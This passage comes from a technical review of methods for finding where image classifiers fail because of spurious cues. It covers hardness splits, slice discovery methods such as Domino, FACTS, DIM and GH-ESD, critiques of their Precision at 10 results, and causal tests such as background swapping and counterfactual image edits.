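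On ImageNet, contrast made the hardness ratio worse. The ratio was 23% to 24% for TopS and 18% to 19% for FPDiff, and it was nearly the same across three quite different networks. The sentence list for ImageNet included 1,000 class names, and the hard subset included false positives, so it is difficult to say which feature of the set-up was responsible.

The two halves of the NICO++ table can't be compared line by line because the splits differ in their score, their number of clusters and the set of sentences that count as failures. The table does show that the per-class version recovers most of the known failures when the sentence list contains them.

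Hardness ratios near 50% are hard to judge without knowing what a random choice would score. The whole-set split returns at most 45 sentences, three for each of 15 clusters. Combined with FPDiff's true positive rate and Jaccard index at 95%, this implies that at most about 36% of the 130 sentences described real failures, so a random choice would be expected to score no higher than that. FPDiff and PDiff therefore did better than random, but TopS, at 29%, may not have.

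### Sensitivity to the margin and the number of clusters

Changing β changes which sentences count as real failures, but not the procedure's output. Csurka and colleagues varied β from 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations on the whole-set split labelled 85%. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, this would lower the cut-off from about 65% accuracy to about 38%. Every rule scored lower as β grew, but FPDiff stayed ahead throughout, so its lead doesn't depend on counting mild failures.

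The number of clusters was tested on a large set of driving scenes from India. The results were very poor with one hard and one easy cluster, which amounts to comparing all hard images with all easy ones. The true positive rate rose for every rule as the number of clusters increased from 1 to 100, partly because each extra cluster can add three sentences to the output. On the other measures, 15 clusters was a reasonable compromise.

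Using more sentences per cluster had a similar effect. The true positive rate and the Jaccard index improved, while the hardness ratio stayed roughly level for every rule except FPDiff. FPDiff did best with a single sentence, so its first choice was more reliable than its second or third.

These tests used a different task and split the images by entropy, so the numbers don't apply to NICO++, but using a single cluster would probably fail there too. Averaging images of birds in water, on rock and in dim light gives a prototype that resembles none of them, and the sentence closest to it may be no more specific than "a bird".

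### How the split misleads

Some images end up in the hard subset because their labels are wrong. If an image labelled "bird" shows a squirrel, a good classifier gives "bird" a low probability. A few such errors make little difference when the classifier gets many images in a class wrong. But in a class of 300 images with 97% accuracy, only nine are misclassified, and if six of those have wrong labels, they may form their own cluster. Two annotators checked each NICO++ image, which reduces this risk. Looking at the images in a cluster before trusting its description can reveal any labelling errors that remain.

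Other images would be hard for any classifier, so a sentence such as "a blurry photo of a bird" may describe a real failure unrelated to the bias. A control model would probably do badly on these images too.

The easy subset contains every image that the classifier gets right with confidence, including those it gets right because of a spurious cue. A bird on grass can be easy because of the grass, even if the bird is barely visible. The procedure looks for sentences that fit the hard images and not the easy ones, so it may return "a bird in the water" and no sentence about grass. That result describes a context where the classifier fails, but the cue it relies on is in the easy images. Looking for sentences that fit an easy cluster but not its nearest hard one would be a way to search for that cue that takes little extra work. Either result is only a hypothesis until an experiment tests it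 by changing the suspected cue.

Contrasting hard clusters with easy ones can also remove correct descriptions. On ACDC, TopS correctly selected sentences about night and evening. The other three rules missed them because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes. They selected fog and rain instead, which described the images accurately but did not lower the model's performance enough to count as failures. When Csurka and colleagues split the images by the overlap between predicted and true regions, the contrasting rules did find the night scenes. These rules could miss dim light on NICO++ in the same way if some birds in dim light were easy and others hard. Running TopS alongside FPDiff takes almost no extra work and gives some protection against this.

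The procedure can only return sentences from its list. On WildDash 2, a list built from the dataset's own labels had one sentence for each of 74 kinds of object, but none about lighting or most kinds of weather. Only five of the 74 described real failures: tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. The hardness ratio of FPDiff was 10% with this list and 71% with the 148 sentences that Csurka and colleagues wrote themselves. When the cause is not on the list, the rules still return three sentences per cluster, with no warning that none of them fits.

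This also limits what the NICO++ results prove. The 130 sentences came from the same class and context labels that defined the bias, so the list was sure to include sentences describing it. A developer who doesn't know what the bias is can't count on that. Asking a language model for sentences widens the list but adds many near-duplicates and oddities, such as "pajama weather", which GPT-3.5 suggested as a weather condition. Csurka and colleagues consider captioning the images and taking sentences from the captions, but reject this for now because it is expensive and would have to be repeated for every new dataset.

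Even a cluster with a real common cause can get a poor description. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that group misclassified images and then describe each group, and found that the descriptions sometimes matched the failures badly. The low coverage on NICO++ is consistent with this finding: in the per-class split at 95%, a sentence chosen by FPDiff was true of only about a third of the images in its cluster on average. The other two thirds may have failed for some other reason.

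### Sorting images into a tree during training

The split described so far happens after training and needs the true class of every image. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) build the split into the classifier, in a design they call a neural classification tree.

A network first learns to predict the class for only one to three epochs. Each training image it classifies correctly goes to the easy node of its class, and each misclassified image goes to the hard node. For Waterbirds this produces four nodes: easy landbirds, hard landbirds, easy waterbirds and hard waterbirds. In the next stage the network learns to predict the node, which also determines the class. A further stage can divide every node again in the same way. For a new image, which needs no label, the network picks the highest-scoring leaf, a node at the end of the tree.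 The leaf gives the class and an estimate of whether the image resembles those the early network classified correctly or those it misclassified.

The first stage has to be short, because a network that has memorised its training set would assign every image to an easy node. Csurka and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring images from outside the training set.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many of the early mistakes should be bias-conflicting images. Let ρ be the share of training images that are bias-aligned, and let ε be the probability that the early network predicts something other than the class tied to the context. For two classes,

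share of conflicting images among the mistakes = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ÷ [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ at 0.95 and ε at 0.02, the values used for Waterbirds, conflicting images make up 72% of the hard nodes, although they are only 5% of all the images. Raising ε to 0.05 lowers the share to 50%. An ε of 0.02 would mean that the early network is right on only 2% of conflicting images, but its measured accuracy on the worst group of test images was 18.6%. If ε were 0.186 in every group, the share would be 19%. That is still almost four times the share in the training set, but most of the images in the hard nodes would then be aligned images that the early network got wrong. The network may make fewer mistakes on aligned images than this assumes, which would make the share higher.

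After the second stage, the trees separated the groups well. On Waterbirds, 82.2% of landbirds on water went to the hard landbird leaf, and 92.3% of landbirds on land went to the easy one. Similarly, 74.4% of waterbirds on land went to the hard waterbird leaf, and 89.5% of waterbirds on water went to the easy one. On CelebA, 73.3% of blond men went to the hard blond-hair leaf.

These figures give the share of each group that reaches a leaf, which can be high even when the leaf is mixed. At these rates, the hard landbird leaf for the Waterbirds training set would contain about 151 landbirds on water. It could also contain up to 269 landbirds on land, because that group is 19 times as large. With all 269, only 36% of the landbirds in the leaf would be bias-conflicting, compared with at least 91% in a balanced test set at the same rates.

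The tree also had higher worst-group accuracy, averaging 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA over five runs, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for standard training. Garg and colleagues used no context labels, even to decide when to stop adding stages. For that decision, they used the lowest accuracy in any of the tree's own groups as a substitute for worst-group accuracy. The two measures ranked the stages of training similarly, with rank correlations of 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA.

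Heat maps suggest that the leaves respond to different parts of a picture. On Waterbirds, the easy waterbird leaf mostly responded to the water, and the hard one to the bird. This supports the concern that a classifier can get easy images right for the wrong reason. However, the published maps cover only five randomly chosen images per leaf.

The method depends on the context being easier to learn than the object. In one of the five datasets, the task was to classify digits as above four or not, and the digit 8 was rare in training. Standard training already reached 93.9% accuracy in the worst group, so the early network classified many of the rare digits correctly and sent them to the easy node. The rank correlation between the tree's measure and the true worst-group accuracy fell to 0.43. On skin photographs, where coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions, only 47.3% of the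 benign lesions without a patch reached the hard leaf.

Garg and colleagues did not test NICO++. Their most similar dataset has five classes of digits, each with its own colour in 99.5% of the training images. Each combination of a class and an unusual colour has about 13 training images on average, much like the conflicting groups in the 95% version of NICO++. The tree sent 83.7% of the digits with an unusual colour to the hard leaf of their true class, but a plain colour is a far simpler cue than autumn or dim light. The four unusual colours in each class also shared one leaf. On NICO++, birds in water, on rock and in dim light would probably share one too, and an experimenter would still have to cluster that leaf's images to separate the contexts.

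## Grouping the failures when contexts are not labelled

In the NICO++ versions where birds are correlated with grass, a bird photograph can conflict with the bias by showing water, rock, dim light, autumn or a general outdoor scene instead. A classifier may fail in several of these contexts, and a developer who wants to collect better training images needs to know which ones. Slice discovery searches automatically, without context labels, for coherent sets of images, called slices, on which a model underperforms. Most of the methods below use the class labels, the model's outputs and a CLIP embedding of each image.

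### One boundary between right and wrong

Jain and colleagues developed Failure Directions in 2022. For each class, the method trains a support vector machine, a classifier with a straight boundary, to predict from an image's embedding whether the original model will get that image wrong. The score of an image with embedding x is

score = w · x + b

where w is a direction in the embedding space and b is a constant. Images far out on the "wrong" side of the boundary are the most typical failures.

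One direction is enough if the model fails on a class in only one context. Suppose the embedding had two dimensions, with birds on grass at (0, 0), birds in water at (1, 0) and birds in dim light at (0, 1). If the model fails in water and in dim light, the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 separates its errors from its successes. But birds in water and birds in dim light get the same score, so a list of the worst-scoring images mixes them. If birds in dim light were at (−1, 0) instead, birds on grass would lie between the two failing groups, and no straight line could separate the errors from the successes.

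In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues observed something similar with real images. Their network correctly classified 54.6% of the images in an aquatic mammals class, but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales. The Failure Directions method found a direction that represented dolphins and otters, which the network recognised well. The opposite direction should have represented the failures, but resembled neither beavers nor whales.

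### A mixture over embeddings and predictions

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, can find several slices. It uses a mixture model, which treats every image as coming from one of a fixed number of hidden slices, each with its own typical embedding, class label and predicted label. Fitting starts from a rough grouping. The procedure calculates how likely each image is to belong to each slice, re-estimates the slices from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the result settles. Photographs that look alike and got the same wrong prediction, such as birds on lakes classified as boats, tend to end up in the same slice.

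Yenamandra and colleagues point out two weaknesses in Domino. It fits one mixture to all the classes and only discourages slices from mixing them, so a slice can contain both birds and boats. It also takes its predictions from a network trained in the standard way, which may have learned enough about the objects to classify many bias-conflicting images correctly. The predictions then don't separate those images from the bias-aligned ones.

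### Amplifying the bias first

Yenamandra and colleagues designed FACTS, short for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice", to avoid both problems. They first make the classifier worse on purpose, by training it to minimise

average loss + λ × ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ measures the size of the network's weights and λ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights. They draw the classes equally often, because otherwise the restricted network might predict the largest class for everything.

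Strong weight decay helps because predicting from the context adds little to the weight penalty and, in the 95% version of NICO++, lowers the loss on about 95% of the images. Fitting the rest takes extra weights, either to recognise the objects or to memorise individual photographs. When λ is large, those weights increase the penalty more than they reduce the loss, so the network gives many conflicting images a low probability for their true class. At its highest training accuracy, the amplified network had an accuracy gap of 0.23 on the training images, compared with 0.001 for standard training. A rule that used only the context would have a gap of 1, so the amplified network still recognised many of the objects.

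This seems to contradict the earlier finding that weight decay weakens the effect of rare artificial patterns. The results probably differ because of how many images contain the cue. Learning a pattern found in three images reduces the training loss too little to offset the penalty on the weights it requires, whereas learning a context shared by most of a class reduces the loss enough.

Choosing λ requires no context labels. For each value between 0.001 and 2, Yenamandra and colleagues take the network at its highest training accuracy and calculate how much the probability of the true class varies within each class. They keep the λ with the largest average variance. The variance is small when there is too little decay, because nearly every image gets a probability close to 1, and also when there is too much, because every image gets about one sixth. If 95% of a class got 0.95 and the rest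 got 0.05, the variance would be about 0.04. Mislabelled or blurred images would also raise it, so a high variance doesn't prove that the network has learned the context.

To check the result, they ranked the training images from lowest to highest probability and measured how well the ranking put conflicting images first. The average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.14 with standard training to 0.31 with amplification, but many aligned images still ranked above conflicting ones. The best network they could have chosen with context labels reached 0.36.

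The next stage fits a separate mixture model to each class, using held-out images. It looks for the slices that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ pⱼ × P(zᵢ | slice j) × P(bᵢ | slice j)^α

Here zᵢ is the CLIP embedding of image i, bᵢ is that image's six raw class scores (logits) from the amplified network, and pⱼ is the share of images in slice j. The exponent α, which was 0.25 for the 95% version, sets the weight given to the class scores. The embedding keeps slices visually coherent, and the class scores separate aligned from conflicting images.

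The paper uses 36 slices per class. At the 95% level, the biased validation set has 173 photographs of plants, an average of fewer than five per slice. A developer sees the slices in order of accuracy, starting with the worst. For birds, the first two slices showed birds in water and birds at sunset. A slice of birds on grass had an accuracy of 100%, so it was easy to discard.

### Precision at 10 and its chance level

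Studies of slice discovery usually report Precision at 10, which compares the slices with the true groups:

Precision at 10 = average over true groups of [max over slices (top ten images of the slice that belong to the group ÷ 10)]

If eight of the top ten images in the best-matching slice show birds in water, the birds-in-water group scores 0.8. The NICO++ result is the average of these scores over the 30 bias-conflicting groups.

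Random slices do surprisingly well on this measure. The balanced test set has 300 images of each class, 50 in each context, so ten random birds include 1.7 birds in water on average, or 17%. But the measure picks the best slice for each group afterwards, using the context labels, and one of many random slices will usually contain more birds in water than average. Approximate expected scores for random slices within a class are:

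| Slices per class | Expected Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 36 | 40–44% |

The bottom row gives a range because splitting 300 images into 36 slices leaves only about eight images in each. The expected score is about 44% if every slice can supply ten images, and about 40% if slices fall short and the formula still divides by ten. In 2024, Csurka and colleagues measured scores of 29.7% to 33.0% for random slices. These scores are somewhat below the calculated value for ten slices, perhaps because of how the team made the random slices, but they confirm that the baseline is well above zero.

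### The original results

These are the scores that Yenamandra and colleagues reported in 2023:

| Test set | Failure Directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++ 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++ 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The score of 0.19 for Failure Directions barely reflects the quality of its ranking. The method produces one list of ten images per class, and each image belongs to one context, so the list can't cover five groups well. The best possible average is 0.20, and a random list would get 0.17. At 0.19, about 95% of the listed images were bias-conflicting, so the method found failures almost perfectly but didn't separate them into groups.

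FACTS also beats chance by less than it beats Domino. It scores 12 to 22 points above the expected score for 36 random slices. Domino scores lower than random slices within each class would, probably because some of its slices mix classes. The evidence therefore supports FACTS, but much of the difference between 0.27 and 0.62 may come from grouping each class separately.

The Waterbirds scores are weak evidence for any method. Half of the test images in each class show the unusual background, so 36 random slices per class should score about 0.82.

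Precision at 10 also ignores most of a group. Yenamandra and colleagues report that FACTS recovered 34% of the true group on average, and Domino 15%, when they took as many images from the best-matching slice as the group contained. The measure also doesn't penalize a method for producing many slices. With 36 slices in each of six classes, ten images per slice would make 2,160 images, more than the whole test set. The measure is useful to a developer only if the failing slices come near the top of the list. FACTS had an average precision of 0.97 for ranking the conflicting slices first, against 0.92 for Domino.

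### Why the other class scores help

Yenamandra and colleagues removed parts of the mixture model to find out which information mattered on the 95% version:

| Information in the mixture | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted label | 0.26 |
| CLIP embedding | 0.38 |
| CLIP embedding and predicted label | 0.38 |
| All six class scores | 0.58 |
| CLIP embedding and all six class scores | 0.62 |

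The class scores alone do nearly as well as the full method, while the embedding alone does no better than random slices. Taking the class scores from a standard network instead of the amplified one lowered the full method's score to 0.36, so the method needs both the amplification and the full list of class scores.

The amplified network works as a context detector because it has learned to associate rock with mammals and water with boats. It might give a bird on rock probabilities of 0.60 for "bird" and 0.30 for "mammal", and a bird in water 0.60 for "bird" and 0.30 for "waterways". Both images have the same predicted label and the same probability for the true class, so only the scores for the other classes can be used to tell their contexts apart.

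NICO++ is unusually favourable to this approach, because Yenamandra and colleagues tied every context to a different class. If rock and autumn were both tied to mammals, birds in either context would get a high "mammal" score, and the method would have to separate the two groups by their embeddings. A context tied to no class, such as fog, would not clearly affect the scores. The results on NICO++ therefore probably overstate how well FACTS would separate contexts in an ordinary image collection.

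### The 2024 re-run

Csurka and colleagues ran the published FACTS code and compared it with Domino and with plain clustering. For plain clustering, they assigned every test image to the nearest of the ten easy and hard clusters in its class. They could not reproduce the numbers in the FACTS paper. They therefore ran the code with three random seeds and printed the averages, shown here as percentages for the balanced test set:

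| Method | Biased fit, 75% | Biased fit, 85% | Biased fit, 95% | Balanced fit, 75% | Balanced fit, 85% | Balanced fit, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 26.0 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| FACTS | 53.3 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 63.6 | 68.9 |
| Plain clustering | 51.3 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.3 |

"Biased fit" means the method formed its slices on the biased validation set, as in the FACTS paper. Fitted this way, FACTS scored about three points below its original results at 75% and 95%. Domino scored two points above its original result at 75% and almost ten below at 95%. The middle level is not comparable because the original paper used 90%.

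The number of slices may explain part of the difference. Csurka and colleagues used ten per class, the default in the published code, while the paper reports 36. Using ten instead of 36 lowers the expected score for random slices by four to eight points, more than the shortfall for FACTS. A method that finds real groups depends less on lucky matches, but it also benefits from more slices. The slice count doesn't readily explain why Domino rose at one level and fell at another. Neither study reports results for both counts, so the cause remains uncertain.

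The re-run still supports the main claim for FACTS, which beat plain clustering by 17 points at 95% but by only two at 75%. Csurka and colleagues suggest that their clusters had too few conflicting images. Their method also uses only the probability of the true class, so it cannot use the information about context in the other scores.

All three methods improved when they formed their slices on the balanced images. Domino gained 35 points at 95%, far more than the margin by which it trailed plain clustering on the biased set. Adding photographs from unusual settings to the validation set may therefore help a developer more than switching methods. However, the scores for slices formed on the balanced images are somewhat inflated, because the methods were tested on the same images.

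### Scores that exceed their own maximum

Csurka and colleagues also tested the slices on the biased validation set, but some of those results are impossible under their printed formula. At the 95% level, they count 105 conflicting images across 30 groups, with at most seven in any group. The formula always divides by ten, so even a perfect slice for a group of seven scores only 70%. The average across all 30 groups can't be higher than 105 ÷ 300, or 35%.

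The printed scores for slices formed on the balanced images are 39.9% for FACTS and 66.1% for plain clustering. Plain clustering has 46.5% when the slices are formed on the biased images. The random baseline is also odd because it rises from 12.6% at the 75% level to 14.6% at the 95% level, although chance matches should become less common as the conflicting groups shrink.

One possible explanation is a different denominator. *GH-ESD* defines Precision at 10 by dividing by ten, or by the size of the slice if it has fewer than ten images, so a slice of two images, both from the right group, scores 100%. The re-run may have used the same rule without reporting it, but the printed counts could also be wrong, as they appear to be at other levels.

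The paper does not settle the question, so readers should not interpret the biased-test columns. One of its conclusions depends on those columns. Csurka and colleagues describe plain clustering as more robust than FACTS and Domino because it scored about as well on the biased test as on the balanced one.

### Several directions for one class

In the study with the aquatic mammals, Zhang and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the single boundary. Their method, DIM (2024), uses partial least squares, a technique that looks for patterns shared by two sets of measurements. One set is the CLIP embedding x of each image in a class. The other, z, records the classifier's behaviour on that image, such as its loss, its class scores and whether it was right. The method finds the directions w and h, both of length 1, that maximise the average of

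(w · x) × (h · z)

The result is a visual direction that varies with the classifier's behaviour. DIM then subtracts the part of x and z that this direction explains and repeats the search on what is left, so each round produces a new direction. It assigns every validation image to the direction with the highest score and flags the directions whose images the classifier labels least accurately.

Zhang and colleagues tested DIM on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones. They trained a network on the broad classes and treated the five narrow classes inside each as hidden subgroups. DIM identified 57.5% of the subgroups on which the network did badly, compared with 45.0% for Failure Directions and 35.0% for Domino. A version of DIM that used only the main visual differences, and not the classifier's behaviour, identified 52.5%.

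These differences are small in absolute terms. With two weak subgroups in each of the 20 classes, the percentages correspond to 23, 18, 14 and 21 correct subgroups out of 40. Picking two of five subgroups at random would identify 40% on average, so Failure Directions and Domino were close to guessing, and guidance from the classifier's behaviour added only two correct subgroups. The methods ranked in the same order on Breeds, a set of 13 broad classes drawn from ImageNet, where DIM scored 61.5% and the version without guidance scored 53.8%.

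Zhang and colleagues used the discovered subgroups to select extra training images, which raised accuracy on the weakest subgroup of CIFAR-100 from 24.8% to 35.6% on average. Selecting images with Failure Directions raised it to 33.7%.

DIM has not been compared directly with FACTS on these tests, and Zhang and colleagues did not use NICO++. They also assumed they knew the number of subgroups. Beavers and whales are different kinds of animal rather than one animal in different contexts, and CIFAR-100 has equally many training images of each. The results show that several directions can represent several weaknesses better than a single direction can, but they don't show whether DIM can separate contexts when a spurious correlation makes some combinations of class and context rare.

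### Starting from a description

All the methods above group images first and describe the groups afterwards, whereas *GH-ESD* reverses the order. Given a short account of the task, a language model lists conditions under which a classifier might fail, such as "a bird at night". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes a sample of the images, and the language model uses details that recur in these descriptions to form further hypotheses.

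The vision-language model then decides how well each image fits each hypothesis. It answers "yes" or "no", and the method converts the model's raw scores for the two answers, s_yes and s_no, into a number between 0 and 1:

match = exp(s_yes) ÷ [exp(s_yes) + exp(s_no)]

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the match improves. To test this, the method takes the images with a match above 0.5, sorts them and fits a straight line of error against match within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window is above 0.2.

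Using the steepest window makes this a lenient test. Suppose a window contains five images with matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the classifier gets only the last one wrong. The slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold, but one error is not evidence of a trend. *GH-ESD* also describes a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. The two versions identified real failures about equally well on an object detection benchmark. The stricter one remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses, so it is the safer choice.

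On NICO++, the method's Precision at 10 was 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69 at the 75%, 90% and 95% levels. FACTS scored 0.56, 0.60 and 0.62, based on figures copied from the original paper. A version of FACTS that uses heat maps scored 0.60, 0.67 and 0.65, slightly higher than the method at the 90% level.

This comparison does not test discovery fairly, because *GH-ESD*'s language model was given a task description that named all six NICO++ contexts. *GH-ESD* therefore started with rock, water and dim light on its list, while FACTS had to find them in the data. *GH-ESD*'s score on NICO++ mainly measures how well a vision-language model can find photographs of a named context. Consistent with this, replacing the language model changed the score at 95% by at most two points, but replacing the vision-language model with SigLIP, which only compares embeddings, lowered it from 0.69 to 0.51.

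The score stayed well below 1 even when the contexts were named. A likely reason is that contexts overlap. A photograph can fit two descriptions but has only one context label, so a correct match can count as an error.

The object-detection benchmark is better evidence that the method can find failures nobody has listed, because its task description covered types of error but not the particular failures that experts had identified. The method's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. Used alone, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62, while those drawn from the images reached only 0.21. Most of the performance therefore came from difficulties that a language model could anticipate, which is much harder to do for a link as arbitrary as the one between plants and dim light.

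*GH-ESD* also compares how well the slices help repair a classifier. The experiment retrained only the classifier's last layer, using images that matched the discovered slices strongly or weakly, and averaged ten runs. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.2% with GH-ESD's slices, 82.7% with Domino's and 60.0% with FACTS's. Domino and FACTS differed by almost 23 points despite having the same Precision at 10 there. The repair procedure may not suit FACTS, but a developer who wants to fix a classifier should compare methods by worst-group accuracy after the repair rather than by slice precision.

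## Confirming that a suspected cue causes the errors

Suppose slice discovery returns a set of misclassified birds, most of them in water. The errors are correlated with water, but water may not cause them. Birds in water may be further from the camera, half submerged, or of different species from birds on grass, and any of these differences could make them harder to recognise. To test whether water is the cause, an experimenter has to change the water while keeping the bird the same and see whether the prediction changes.

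An experimenter can test whether a suspected cue causes errors in four main ways: swap the background, show the cue without the object, edit one property of the photograph with an image generator, or retrain the classifier on data without the correlation. Each method can produce misleading results, so each needs a control. Even if a cue can change a classifier's predictions, it may account for very few of the classifier's errors.

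### Changing the background behind the same object

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a background-swapping test called ImageNet-9. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. The researchers cut out each object with a segmentation program and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In one version, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In another, it comes from a photograph of a random class.

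Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can cause errors by themselves. Both versions have these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the class of the background. These are the results for two ResNet-50 networks (accuracies in percent, losses in percentage points):

| Training images | Unmodified test images | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Loss from pasting | Loss from the background's class |
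|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |

The first network loses more than twice as many points as the second because of the background's class. Without the same-class version as a control, the two would seem equally dependent on backgrounds, since they lose 20.7 and 19.9 points in total.

Replacing the background with plain black is a poorer test. A network trained on a smaller set of the nine classes dropped from 86.0% accuracy on unmodified images to 63.2% on black backgrounds. The drop could be because the network relied on the missing background or because it had never seen a black one.

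Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because they tried many backgrounds for each object. In unmodified photographs, backgrounds caused far fewer errors. For about 3% of the test images, the network trained on the smaller set predicted the same wrong class for the whole picture and for the background alone, but classified the object correctly on a random background. It misclassified about 14% of the images, so misleading backgrounds explain roughly a fifth of its errors. By contrast, for about 35% of the images, it needed the background to predict the correct class.

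A hard subset also needs the same-class control because the classifier got every image in it wrong, so almost any alteration will correct a few of them by chance. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 images of birds in water. After the birds are pasted onto new backgrounds, it might get 15 right on other water backgrounds, 55 on sand and 70 on grass. If sand is not correlated with any class, the 40-point difference between sand and new water estimates how much the original water contributed to the errors. The result on grass would exaggerate this effect in the NICO++ versions where grass predicts "bird", because the grass itself makes the right answer more likely.

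Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested whether pasting artefacts explain the effect of unusual backgrounds. They pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 composite pictures, then ranked the objects by how dissimilar their class was to the background's original class, as measured from the weights of ten trained classifiers. Averaged over 35 models, accuracy was 14.5 points lower for the least similar objects than for the most similar ones.

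The objects' size and position hardly varied with dissimilarity. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, Bersch and colleagues measured the differences in brightness and colour across each object's edge. Accounting for these differences left the decline almost unchanged, at 0.58 points per 100 ranks, so unnatural edges don't explain it.

Some of the decline came from the choice of objects. It shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9 after accounting for placement and for the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. All 35 models still became less accurate on average as dissimilarity increased. But on some backgrounds accuracy rose with dissimilarity, more often on scenes such as rooms and roads than on natural scenes. An average over many backgrounds may therefore not apply to water, so an experimenter who suspects water has to test it specifically.

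Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information from them. In some errors, many patches pointed to the correct class, which was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. This suggests that the background narrowly outweighed an object the network had detected. However, most of the fall in accuracy came from images where few patches pointed to the object.

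### Showing the cue without the object

If a classifier labels a picture "hummingbird" when the picture contains no hummingbird, something else in it must be enough to trigger that label. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues used this idea in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) to look for spurious cues across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

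To find such cues, they split a trained network's score for each class into a sum of components, each reflecting one way that class's training images differ from one another. A researcher looked at ten components per class and the images that activated them most, and selected the components that seemed to reflect spurious features. After a second person checked the selections, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

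Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million web photographs for ones that activated a spurious component but did not contain the object. For cues with too few suitable photographs, such as hummingbird feeders, they also searched Flickr. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 images for each of 100 features. Two people confirmed that each image showed the cue and not the object.

The dataset can't be used to measure how often a classifier mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept an image only if at least two of four classifiers already predicted the class. A high error rate on these images is therefore partly a result of this selection. The researchers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random photograph of the real object gets a higher score for its class than a random cue-only photograph. A classifier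 that ignores the cue should have an AUC close to 1.

In 2023, a large network trained only on the standard ImageNet classes had an average AUC of 0.803, meaning it scored the cue-only picture higher in about one comparison in five. The same design had an AUC of 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes in that collection.

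Pictures that combine the cue with an object from another class are more convincing than pictures of the cue alone. Standard ImageNet has no label for a bird feeder, so "hummingbird" may be the best available answer to a picture of one. Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of bees on a feeder that all four classifiers labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" was one of the available classes. Similarly, classifiers labelled many fountains as fireboats because of the water jet.

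ImageNet-9 includes a cue-only test without this selection problem. Xiao and colleagues cut out the rectangle containing each object and filled the gap with strips of the picture's own background. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes chose the original class for 43.6% of these pictures, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. But the filled area can still reveal the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds chose the original class for about 23% of the same pictures.

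A fairer way to test the feeder's effect would be to collect the photographs before running any classifier and include similar garden scenes without feeders. If a classifier labelled 40% of the feeder pictures and 5% of the others "hummingbird", the feeder would probably have caused most of the difference.

Neuhaus and colleagues also intervened in the classifier itself. They removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from each class score:

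corrected score = original score − Σ max(contribution of spurious component, 0)

In the network used to find the components, this raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The cue therefore affected the score partly through these components, and probably in other ways too, since the AUC remained well below 1.

### Editing one property of a photograph

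Pasting can't reproduce a condition such as dim lighting, but an image generator can, at least in principle, change one property of a photograph and keep the rest the same. The result is called a counterfactual image.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a quick way to make such images. It starts from the photograph's embedding z in a pretrained network such as CLIP. A dictionary supplies many directions in the embedding space, each meant to represent a property such as grass or rail tracks. The edit changes the amount of one property from c to c′:

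z′ = z + (c′ − c)v

Here v is that property's direction, and c′ is the largest or smallest value found in a set of validation images. A generator then creates an image from z′, using stored information about the original to preserve details such as pose and layout. The classifier under test labels the new image. Bender and colleagues count a "verified flip" if the label changes and a second measurement confirms that the property moved in the intended direction.

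They checked the method on a cue they had planted by selecting training photographs so that water jets helped to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. The water-jet direction produced the most verified flips. Calculations on the vectors predicted 444 flips for this direction, but only 109 of the redrawn pictures changed the classifier's answer, and 92 passed the second check. Another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips and only four verified ones. A prediction based on vectors alone is therefore weak evidence that a property affects the classifier.

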